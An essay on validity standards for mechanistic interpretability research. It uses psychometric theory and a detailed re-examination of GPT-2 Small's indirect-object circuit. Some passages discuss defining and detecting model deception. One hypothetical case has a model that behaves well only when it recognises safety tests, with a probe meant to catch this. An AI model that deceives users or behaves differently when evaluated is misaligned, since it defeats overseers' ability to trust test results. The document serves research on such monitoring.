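At normal speed, each typist is 20 words per minute faster than the one before and makes 4 fewer errors. A single factor, typing ability, explains these differences perfectly. But when any one typist speeds up by 10 words per minute, they make 2 more errors. Ability can't explain this pattern, because it stays the same over a typist's three attempts. The factor that explains the differences between the three typists is therefore not at work within any of them.

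In *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), Molenaar argued that results transfer between populations and individuals only under a condition called ergodicity. Each person's measurements must have stable statistical properties over time, and the same model must describe everyone. People rarely come close to meeting this condition, though particles in a gas do. Molenaar and colleagues also simulated people whose internal structures had one, two or more factors. A model with only one or two factors fitted the differences between these people very well, even when most of them had some other structure.

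Borsboom and colleagues make the same point with an example in which Einstein has to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence may explain why Einstein scores higher than John, but it isn't one of these steps.

Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must act within individuals. Borsboom replied the same year in *What is causal about individual differences?* and credited him with spelling out the strong assumptions that users of latent variable models make. Whoever is right, a factor that researchers have found only by comparing people is not yet evidence of a mechanism inside any one of them.

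The same mistake is easy to make with language models. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on arithmetic and 35, 55 and 75 on logic. The scores are perfectly correlated, so a single "reasoning" factor explains them. In the largest model, ablating one group of heads lowers arithmetic from 80 to 30 and leaves logic at 75. Ablating another group lowers logic from 75 to 25 and leaves arithmetic at 80. The two skills depend on different heads, and they may rise together only because larger models are better at both. The reverse inference can also fail, because a circuit that performs addition in every model won't explain why some models add better than others.

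A researcher who takes a term for a difference between systems and applies it to a part of one system threatens the study's construct validity. Researchers can avoid this by matching the data to the claim. They can test a claim about one model by varying the prompts and interventions within that model, but they need data from many models to test a claim about why models differ.

Checking whether the two levels agree is easier in networks than in people. Borsboom and colleagues call a construct locally homogeneous if it has the same structure within each person as between people, which might be true of mood. It is locally heterogeneous if the structure differs from person to person, and locally irrelevant if it explains only differences between people, as a perfectly stable trait would. To study one person's responses properly, a psychologist would have to ask the same question many times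 and erase the person's memory after each answer, which test theorists have imagined doing by brainwashing. A researcher can get the same effect with a frozen network by starting a new conversation each time.

The two levels can also inform each other. Borsboom and Haslbeck note that scientists learned largely by comparing people that smoking causes cancer, although the disease develops within individuals. They recommend stating a theory formally enough to derive what it predicts at each level. For example, a theory of induction heads should predict that ablating them makes a model worse at continuing repeated sequences, and that models with weaker induction heads are worse at this even without ablation.

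### No agreed population

The developers of a personality test usually say whom it is for. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test intended for English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, whose developers use a sample of those adults to choose the questions and interpret the scores. A language model doesn't belong to that population, and it isn't clear which one it does belong to. It could be all the models that companies have released, or all those that someone could train with current methods. Even the released models aren't independent cases, because many share training text and some are modified copies of others.

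This affects statistical conclusion validity as well as external validity, since an interval computed from prompts given to one model doesn't apply to other models. A researcher could instead list the models of interest, such as every size in one family, test them all and report each result separately, without assuming that the list is a random sample.

Seeds are the exception, because a researcher can draw them at random. Barez and colleagues recommend running an interpretability method with several seeds and reporting both the findings that recur and those that don't. The same logic also applies to the seeds used to train the network. A few seeds still leave a lot of uncertainty, though. If a mechanism appears in all nine networks tested, as many as 28% of seeds could still lack it, since nine successes in a row would then happen about 5% of the time (0.72 to the power of 9). Training a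 large model nine times is also too expensive for most researchers.

The population of prompts may not exist yet when a study takes place, because people change what they ask as they learn what a model can do. A company's logs provide a real population, but only of past requests. A generator with known rules, like Wilam's for Python code, provides an artificial population that other researchers can sample again. In either case, the researcher should say which population the interval refers to.

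### Constructs that people made for people

Sühr and colleagues argue against interpreting a language model's answers to a personality test as its personality. They compare this to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists define personality by differences in how people think, feel and behave, and some of those terms may not apply to a model.

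Even if a model and people get similar scores on a personality test, the test may not measure the same thing in both. On the test that Sühr and colleagues discuss, half of the questions have reversed scoring, so someone who strongly agrees with both "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet" gets 5 for one answer and 1 for the other. A model that gives the same answer to every question will therefore score 3 on the scale from 1 to 5, while the human averages for the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66. Sühr and colleagues report that some fairly large models seem to answer this way.

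Belief and deception raise the same problem for construct validity. In the study of lie detectors, two teams labelled role-play in opposite ways because they disagreed about whether a lie requires an attempt to mislead. A person who deceives usually has an intention, an expectation about what the listener will believe, and perhaps some discomfort. A network might have counterparts to all, some or none of these.

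*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) recommends defining a computational analog, which keeps a construct's role in a theory but allows for a different mechanism. For deception, a researcher might require that the model has information that a statement is false, that later layers use this information, and that the model asserts the statement more often when a user's false belief would help the model complete its task. This definition requires neither discomfort nor conscious intention. But the researcher can't rely on existing research on people to support the analog, and has to test its relations to other properties again.

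Freiesleben would start from an established theory of human abilities, because readers will interpret a word like "reasoning" as they do for people, and revise the theory if the abilities turn out to be related differently in models. This is sensible for benchmarks, where the human meaning is often the reason for running the test. In studies of a model's internals, it could lead researchers to look for parts that match human concepts and miss a mechanism that has no name in psychology. It is safer to start with a neutral description, such as "the direction that separates statements the model accepts from those it rejects".

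### Whether the attribute exists

The causal theory in Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden's *The Concept of Validity* (2004) makes the problem worse, because it requires the attribute to exist and to cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this requirement is hard to defend for language models and considers what the theory's supporters could say instead. They could stop using benchmarks to measure capabilities in models altogether, but Freiesleben finds that too restrictive, since talk of capabilities helps people predict what a model will do. They could also equate a capability with the behaviour itself. But success on reasoning tasks doesn't cause success on tasks about other people's beliefs, so the theory would lose its distinctive causal element.

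Interventions on internals offer a better reply, because they can test the causal condition more directly than any study of people can. Borsboom and colleagues contrast intelligence with height. If we give Einstein platform shoes, he can reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person would, but nobody knows how to raise his intelligence by a chosen amount and test him again. With steering, a researcher can do something close to this in a network by moving an activation a chosen distance along a direction and rerunning the test.

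The height example also suggests a stricter experiment than ordinary steering. Suppose two versions of a model differ by 3 units along a direction thought to represent caution, and the more cautious version refuses 20% more requests. The researcher adds 3 units to the less cautious version. If it then refuses the same additional requests, the direction has the same effect within one model as between the two. If it refuses 20% more requests but the additional ones are different, the versions must differ in some other way.

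A positive result would support the causal half of Borsboom's definition. It would not establish that the attribute is caution, because the direction might represent something else that makes refusals more likely, such as the user's apparent age. For a narrow construct like "the previous token was a comma", the researcher can define the attribute exactly and check it on any text, so realism is easy to defend. For deception, a researcher can have good evidence that a direction is real and causes false answers, and still not know whether "deception" is the right name for it.

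If developers train a model to score well on a measure, the score may stop tracking the property it used to track, so they need to validate the measure again with evidence that was not used in the training.

### When the process is the object of study

*From Prompts to Constructs* lists the five sources of validity evidence that American testing standards recognise: test content, response processes, the internal structure of the scores, relations to other variables, and the consequences of using the scores. Response processes are the mental steps people take to reach an answer. A psychologist can ask people to think aloud, but can't watch the reasoning itself.

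*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns of "mechanistic substitution", in which a language model gets the right answer by matching statistical patterns instead of by the process the test assumes. The paper suggests reading the model's written reasoning for clues and, if the weights are available, ablating components. Written reasoning is weak evidence by itself, since it may not have produced the answer.

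Other researchers don't look inside the model. Pita (2026), for example, studies a language model that labels texts for social scientists in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*. Agreement with human labels shows that the model is reliable, but the model could have reached those labels through a shortcut. Pita therefore breaks the construct into parts, has the model quote evidence for each part, and combines the results by a stated rule. This makes the labelling easier to audit, but it doesn't show how the model judged each part.

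A mechanistic claim is a conclusion about the process a model uses, so that process can't also be independent evidence for the claim. If a researcher finds a circuit by patching, the circuit diagram isn't a further reason to believe that the model works that way. Independent evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as new interventions or the model's behaviour on inputs where the proposed process would produce unusual results.

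Behaviour alone can sometimes provide a severe test. Pita describes a study in which McCoy and colleagues tested models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that the models just checked whether the sentences shared most of their words, so they wrote examples for which that rule gives the wrong answer. Accuracy fell below 10%, although guessing would have given 50% and expert annotators scored 97%. McCoy and colleagues obtained good evidence about the process the models used without examining their activations. A claim to have found a circuit for logical inference should pass the same test.

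Borsboom and colleagues come closest to this approach within test theory. In 2004 they argued that validation should examine the processes by which an attribute affects the scores, not the attribute's correlations with other attributes. But their example of Einstein suggests that a complete account of a process may have no part that corresponds to the construct. A full explanation of a false answer might include heads that retrieve the fact, heads that detect an instruction to hide it, and a later layer that gives the instruction more weight. None is a deception component, yet the model as a whole may have deceived someone. For interpretive validity, the researcher should say whether "deception" describes one component or the combined activity of all the components.

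### Standards from neuroscience and engineering

Neuroscience is in some ways a closer match than psychology, because neuroscientists also record and disrupt parts of a system to learn what each one does. Hu and colleagues describe how the field moved from studying single cells that respond to faces, to the information carried by populations of cells, to how the activity of those populations changes over time. Research on image-recognition networks followed a similar path. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Neuroscience therefore offers well-developed standards for distinguishing information that is present from information that the system uses.

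Neuroscience is less helpful for naming features. Neuroscientists have long struggled with reverse inference, such as concluding that a person is afraid because a brain region associated with fear is active, when the region may be active for other reasons. A developer makes the same mistake by labeling a feature "deception" and concluding that the model is deceiving a user whenever the feature activates. Campbell and Fiske's tests for separating a property from others that tend to occur with it address this problem more directly. Neuroscience also has problems with reliability. *Dead Salmons* cites a study in which research groups investigating the same question with the same data got different results.

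Engineers ask whether a device does its job under stated conditions. The necessity and sufficiency scores that Barez and colleagues propose fit this approach, because they measure how much performance depends on a component, regardless of its label. Engineers also don't need a population of models. They might specify that a monitor for one version of a model must catch 95% of false statements about bank fees and flag no more than 1% of true ones, and the bank can test this without a theory of deception.

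This approach works well as long as someone can recognise a failure. False statements about fees are easy to check against a price list, but a monitor for deceptive intent needs correctly labelled examples, and choosing those labels requires a definition of the construct. A specification also doesn't cover conditions that its writers didn't foresee. Someone who knows why the monitor works is more likely to predict where it will fail.

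The best source of standards thus depends on the claim. Engineering standards are enough for a tool whose output can be checked. Neuroscience is most useful for claims about what a component does, and psychology for claims about properties that nobody can observe, which include many claims about safety.

### Whether the vocabulary adds only labels

A sceptic could say that talk of validity only renames what good researchers already do. *Mechanistic Validity* acknowledges that it introduces no new measurement methods. Hewitt and Liang used control tasks for probes in 2019, years before anyone called a missing baseline a failure of measurement validity. *Dead Salmons* sorts many of the same faults into estimation error, misspecification, non-identifiability and a mismatch between the quantity and the claim, without using the validity types. Its terms have precise statistical definitions, whereas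 psychologists have argued for decades about what "construct validity" means. A researcher who has to learn five validity types and 27 criteria may check off the criteria instead of thinking of the experiment that would refute the claim.

Defenders can reply that a label is useful if it points to a test that someone has left out. For example, Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* lists what a reader needs before treating an interchange intervention accuracy as evidence for a mechanism: the scores for random vectors and an untrained model, a comparison with another task, and the share of seeds on which the result recurs. Mechanistic Validity also names common errors, such as "causal overreach", which means citing an ablation on one set of prompts as proof that the model generally uses a circuit. The remedy is to test new prompts rather than run more ablations on the old ones.

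The indirect-object circuit gives this reply some support. It is the most thoroughly analysed circuit in the field, yet Mechanistic Validity lists specificity, confound control, reliability and calibration among the circuit's weakest points. Researchers had spent years mainly on other questions. But this shows the value of a complete checklist, and someone could write an equally complete one in statistical terms.

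An experiment could settle much of this by giving reviewers the same set of papers with known flaws. Half would use the validity types, and the other half would use an equally long list of statistical checks. If both groups found the same flaws, reviewers could use whichever vocabulary they preferred.

The sceptic's case is strongest for internal validity, where people who experiment on networks already have better tools than Campbell had, and weakest for construct validity. A researcher can test a lie detector on sarcasm without knowing the term "discriminant validity", but checking for the faults listed in *Dead Salmons* wouldn't lead them to that test. Campbell and Fiske's matrix requires them to include at least one other property that the detector might be measuring.

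## Combine the evidence into a verdict

Most claims pass some checks and fail others, so reaching a verdict means deciding what the mixed evidence supports. The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small is a good test case because researchers have examined it often. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, calls the task the most replicated in circuit discovery.

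### The original claim

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues built sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name, here "Mary", a higher probability than the giver's name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds all the names, removes any that occur twice and outputs the remaining one.

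They searched backwards from the output with path patching, which changes a head's contribution only along chosen routes. This let them separate heads that affect the output directly from heads that work through other heads. They sorted the 26 heads into seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record, at the word after John's first mention, that "John" came before it |
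| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect at John's second mention that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by way of the word after the first mention |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from John |
| Name-mover | 3 | Attend to Mary and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
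| Backup name-mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are ablated |

Both patching and the weights support the label "name-mover". When Wang and colleagues passed names through the weights of these three heads, the same name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues measured the circuit's 87% faithfulness using mean ablation, replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their averages over sentences from the same template that had three unrelated names. These averages remove information about which name is repeated but keep what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. The 87% therefore measures how well the circuit chooses between names, not whether it can work out that a name is needed.

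Wang and colleagues also reported a test that their circuit failed. If a circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have similar effects. This held for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found some that left a gap of 3.09 logits between the circuit and the model, 87% of the original preference. A simpler circuit with 13 of the 26 heads came closer to the full model's score than the whole circuit did, with a gap of 0.1 logits instead of 0.46, even though it left out the backup heads and the two heads that lower the right name's logit. So a circuit can score high on faithfulness while leaving out heads that the model uses.

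### The same circuit under other ablations

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the circuit again with different methods. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. Ablating connections only at the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified best matches their hypothesis, but it gave a median score well over 100%. Replacing activations with values from another sentence instead of averages lowered the scores, and so did ablating at every token position instead of only the specified ones. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

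Mechanistic Validity cites Miller and colleagues for a fall from 87% to below 50%. They show the comparison in a chart but don't state that number in their text, so it is safer to cite the direction of each change.

Even the order of averaging and dividing changes the score. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 logits on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the logits first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

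These disagreements arise partly because researchers ask different questions. Miller and colleagues describe a tiny transformer that programmers built to calculate what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the value to zero removes the position, so the connection seems essential. Similarly, a researcher who wants the indirect-object circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name should use zero ablation, and one who takes that prediction for granted should use mean ablation.

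### Sentences that break the algorithm

The three-step algorithm has an obvious weak point. If the words "Mary was happy" come between the trip to the store and the gift, both names occur twice, so removing the repeated names leaves none. Wang and colleagues tested their account with sentences like this, and the model favored the giver's name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they repeated the giver's name instead, the rate was 0.4%. The model did worse, as the account predicted, but it was still right most of the time.

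Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such sentences. The table gives the average preference, in logits, for the right name.

| Sentence | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% | – |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% | 1.62 |
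| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% | 0.97 |

The circuit did better than the model because the ablation revealed the answer. In the original circuit, only John's second mention has a route to the heads that detect repetition. Ablating everything else removed the information that "Mary" was repeated too, so the circuit always suppressed "John". A reader who checks only whether faithfulness exceeds a minimum such as 70% would count 259% as a pass.

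Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits and found that the model reuses all 26 heads, with 10 more connections when Mary appears twice and 20 more when she appears three times. They used the same discovery method as Wang and colleagues, so their result doesn't independently confirm the heads. Still, the list of heads did much better in this test than the algorithm did.

### Backups, other tasks and other models

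When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Other heads made up for the loss, so a developer couldn't remove the behaviour by deleting the name movers, even though they do much of the copying in normal operation.

The evidence on specificity is indirect. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the circuit for identifying indirect objects with the circuit for answering questions about the colours of objects on a table. In GPT-2 Medium, the two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads. But in GPT-2 Small, the circuit for ranges of years shares essentially no heads with the indirect-object circuit, so how specific that circuit appears depends on the comparison task.

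*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested specificity by ablation, using newly discovered circuits instead of the 26 heads. Ablating only the components that the indirect-object circuit didn't share with another task's circuit did little harm to performance on the indirect-object task. Ablating circuits made of single neurons harmed their own task more than other tasks, by an average of 29.7% of the original accuracy, but ablating circuits made of whole heads and MLPs did not. The model may therefore have task-specific parts that are smaller than a head.

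The labels also transfer badly between models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* looked for heads with the name-mover attention pattern in other models of about a billion parameters. In a Pythia model, ablating these heads improved performance on indirect objects by 7 percentage points, whereas ablating previous-token heads reduced it by 82. In an OLMo model, ablating the heads with the name-mover pattern reduced performance by 17 points, and ablating the previous-token heads improved it by 6. Ablating both kinds of head together in Pythia made the model prefer the wrong name, so the late heads with the name-mover pattern seem to provide a second route. But a researcher who called them name movers because of their attention pattern would have misjudged their usual role.

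### How an ablation becomes an algorithm

Interpretive validity concerns the last step, from results to a sentence about them. David Marr's three levels of description help show where that sentence claims more than the results support. At the computational level, a cash register adds prices, because a customer owes the sum. At the algorithmic level, it might add digits from right to left and carry. At the implementational level, it does this with gears or transistors. Breaking a gear may show that the gear matters, but not whether the register carries digits.

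Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* describes how papers move between levels without new evidence. Patching yields a list of heads, which is an implementational result. The researcher names the heads after what they seem to do, which is already a claim about a procedure. Soon afterwards, the paper reports that the model "computes indirect object identification" through them. For head 9.9, the three claims need different evidence:

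| Level | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Implementational | Ablating head 9.9 lowers the preference for the right name | Ablation, with weights that fit the role |
| Algorithmic | Head 9.9 copies whichever name the earlier heads have not suppressed | Swaps between inputs that change the output as the algorithm predicts |
| Computational | Head 9.9 helps solve the problem of finding the recipient | Behaviour across many kinds of sentence and several models |

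Mechanistic Validity's case study judges that the evidence for the circuit matches the level of the claim, yet its own table of interventions lists no valid evidence for an algorithm. Wang and colleagues did provide some, by running swaps for one step of the algorithm. They gave the duplicate-token and induction heads' outputs a false signal about where the repeated name first occurred. This lowered the preference for the right name by at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads' outputs did. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore pass on where the repeated name is, much more than which name it is. Makelov and colleagues' direction for the order of the names, which switched three quarters of the model's answers, also supports this step.

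The evidence thus supports a narrower algorithm for these templates, in which GPT-2 Small detects where a name has been repeated and directs the copying heads' attention away from that position. "Remove all names that are duplicated" is too broad, because the model can still choose correctly when both names are duplicated.

The word "the" in "the circuit" also needs evidence, because it implies that there is only one. Mechanistic Validity's case study says that Méloux and colleagues found alternative circuits for this task, but elsewhere the paper correctly says that their exhaustive search was in small logic networks. Mahale's thousands of differing circuits are better evidence of alternatives, since they come from GPT-2 Small and this task. A more accurate phrase is "a circuit that is faithful under path patching and mean ablation".

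A label can correctly describe some of what a component does but be applied to all of it. The *Copy Suppression* paper attributed 76.9% of one attention head's effect on a chosen set of text to copy suppression and called this the head's main role. Under Mechanistic Validity, researchers would report this percentage next to the label so that readers know how much of the effect is unexplained.

The table below combines these results with earlier ones. The entries marked "not run" follow Mechanistic Validity's case study.

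| Check | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fit the label | Passed for name movers | Their weights copy names more than 95% of the time |
| Better than random circuits | Passed | Shi and colleagues' test, even against much larger random circuits |
| Same result on a new sample | Passed | 87% at first, 90% in a later study |
| Sufficiency | Depends on the ablation | Scores from below 0% to above 100% |
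| Necessity | Mixed | Ablating all three name movers costs only 5% |
| New kinds of sentence | Mixed | The model reuses the heads, but the original circuit gives the wrong score |
| Other models | Mixed | Found in GPT-2 Medium; other heads matter in Pythia and OLMo |
| Evidence for the algorithm | Mixed | Swaps support the position signal but not the general rule |
| Completeness | Failed the hardest test | A gap of 3.09 logits |
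| No unnecessary parts | Failed | About 20% of connections can go with little loss |
| Rival circuits ruled out | Failed | Other settings find different circuits |
| Double dissociation from a related task | Not run | – |
| Confidence interval for the 87% | Not run | – |
| Ablation at several strengths | Not run | – |
| Steering through the circuit | Not run | – |

### Tiers with a ceiling

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* uses such a record to place a claim in one of five tiers. A "proposed" claim is precise enough to test but has no causal evidence. A "causally suggestive" claim has evidence of necessity. A "mechanistically supported" claim also needs sufficiency, specificity, consistency and a reliable, calibrated measurement. A "triangulated" claim requires agreement between methods with different assumptions, and a "validated" claim requires a complete account within a stated scope.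 Two other verdicts are outside this order: "underdetermined", when several accounts fit equally well, and "disconfirmed".

A claim can be rated no higher than its weakest type of validity allows. If the instrument is unreliable, the claim stays at "proposed" even with excellent causal evidence. The verdict also has to include the strongest and weakest evidence, the claim's scope, and what would raise it to the next tier.

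The website's pages are inconsistent about the tiers, though. *Verdicts* puts "mechanistically supported" below "triangulated", and Mechanistic Validity's overview of the five types puts it above. The overview also says that no published paper has reached "validated", but Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* gives two examples from toy models. One is a one-layer transformer that learned to add as on a clock face, where counting starts again after a fixed number. Researchers explained every weight matrix and confirmed a prediction about when the model would be most confident. The other is the theory of how toy models store more features than they have neurons.

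The disagreement affects the indirect-object circuit. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* rates it "causally suggestive" because nobody has tested its specificity. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Write a Verdict Statement* would place it one tier higher, since it gives "mechanistically supported" to any claim with evidence of necessity and sufficiency. A sample verdict in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* even lists a specificity of 14.2 for the three name movers, and credits them with the 87% that belongs to all 26 heads. These samples aren't reliable enough to cite as findings.

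"Causally suggestive" is the better of the two ratings, but a single ablation study would get the same rating, even though far more is known about this circuit. The table of checks is therefore more useful than the rating.

### An argument from score to decision

Michael Kane, the test theorist who developed the inferential account of validity, asks the tester to write out each inference between a performance and a decision, state the assumption behind it, and test the most doubtful ones. For example, a college might use an algebra test to decide which students need a remedial course before calculus. It infers a score from the answers, a general level of skill from the score, and likely difficulty in calculus from the level of skill. It also infers that the remedial course will help the students who are likely to struggle. The test may be reliable and predict calculus grades well, but if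 the remedial course doesn't help, the decision is still wrong.

Suppose a developer uses GPT-2 Small to draft messages and wants to flag those in which it may have named the wrong recipient. The plan is to read the S-inhibition heads and raise a flag when they attend to the wrong name. The argument might look like this:

| Inference | Assumption | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From logits to 87% faithfulness | The ablation suits the question | Other reasonable methods give other scores |
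| From the tested sentences to others like them | The sample represents the templates | Good, since a second study got a similar score |
| From templates to customers' messages | The heads work the same way in ordinary text | Doubtful, since one repeated name already changes the connections |
| From the heads' attention to an error | Unusual attention predicts a wrong name | Needs a direct test |
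| From a flag to a correction | The flags catch enough errors to be worth the false alarms | Depends on the product |

The third and fourth inferences are the weakest, and one experiment can test both. The developer could collect 1,000 real messages, mark the wrong names, and check whether the heads predict these errors better than the model's own probability for the name does. If they do, it hardly matters for this purpose whether the circuit is unique or keeps 87% of performance, and if they don't, a better faithfulness score won't help.

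For other uses of the circuit, a different part of the evidence would be weakest. A developer who wants to remove the behaviour has to worry about the backup heads. *CircuitKIT* uses the circuit as a reference, comparing the heads that six discovery algorithms find with the published ones, but that reference may depend on its ablation method. In Miller and colleagues' hand-built transformers, three algorithms seemed to make mistakes when the "true" circuit was based on zero ablation, but made none when it was based on the kind of ablation the algorithms used.

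In Kane's approach, the person who writes the argument may leave out the assumption most likely to fail. A checklist makes that harder, so it makes sense to use the framework's criteria to find the gaps and Kane's chain to decide which ones matter.

### The same evidence for a safety decision

The intended use matters even more when a company cites a model's internals as evidence of safety. In a hypothetical case, a company worries that its model behaves well in safety tests only because it recognises them as tests. The company runs a probe for this recognition on 500 test transcripts, and the probe flags none. In its risk report, the company concludes that the good behaviour is genuine.

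With no flags in 500 transcripts, the true rate of flags is probably below 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The model may therefore have recognised up to 1% of the tests if the probe catches 60% of real cases, or up to 6% if it catches only 10%. The company can measure this hit rate only on transcripts where it knows the model recognised the test. If it created those transcripts by telling the model that it was being tested, the probe may do worse on cases that arise naturally, as happened with the probes for unfaithful reasoning. Even with a perfect probe, the company would still have to infer the model's behaviour in use from its behaviour in these tests.

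An outside reviewer would need the probe, its threshold, the examples behind the hit rate and the number of other probes the company tried. The same probe could be adequate for choosing which transcripts staff should read first, because there it only has to do better than picking at random. Its tier would be the same in both cases, although the evidence is enough only for choosing transcripts.

### Shared auditing and what it costs

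In June 2026, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues proposed in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that researchers audit such claims together and continue after publication. Their paper begins with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because of their methods.

Their proposal has three parts. The first is a public platform for replications, negative results and criticisms that are too small for a paper and now get lost in chat servers and social media threads. The second is a set of short guidelines that researchers write from recurring lessons and that anyone can challenge with evidence. The third is a system that links each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. If an assumption turns out to be false, the system marks the claim as doubtful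 and alerts the people who follow that claim.

The indirect-object circuit shows why the third part would be useful. Mechanistic Validity's case study wrongly attributes the "below 50%" figure to Miller and colleagues. It also gives 87% as the performance lost when researchers ablate the circuit, but 87% is the performance the circuit keeps by itself. Anyone who followed the links to the original papers would notice both errors.

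Lan and colleagues would also let software estimate how probable each claim is and have people check the estimates. Mechanistic Validity rejects single scores because they suggest more precision than the evidence has. The software's estimates will also be far too confident if it treats five papers as independent when they all rely on the same mean ablation.

Lan and colleagues argue that good results in practice don't replace an audit. Even when a steering method seems to steer well, people still have to agree on what steering well means and test whether the benchmark resembles real use. Because some people worry that standards would restrict research, Lan and colleagues keep their guidelines to a minimum and warn against treating them as a checklist of correctness.

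The main drawback is the time it takes from reviewers. Checking someone else's experiment takes effort and brings little prestige, while researchers are under pressure to publish new work. Lan and colleagues hope that public reviewing portfolios and credit for partial contributions will help, but the platform has no users yet. They also leave open who would govern the guidelines and how to enforce them. Tracing claims by hand would take too long, and the AI agents that could do it make mistakes that people have to find.

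Testing gets harder as models get larger. Anyone can download GPT-2 Small and repeat an ablation on an ordinary computer. Exhaustive tests of the largest models would take too much compute, and if a company keeps the weights private, an auditor can't run even one ablation without the company's permission.
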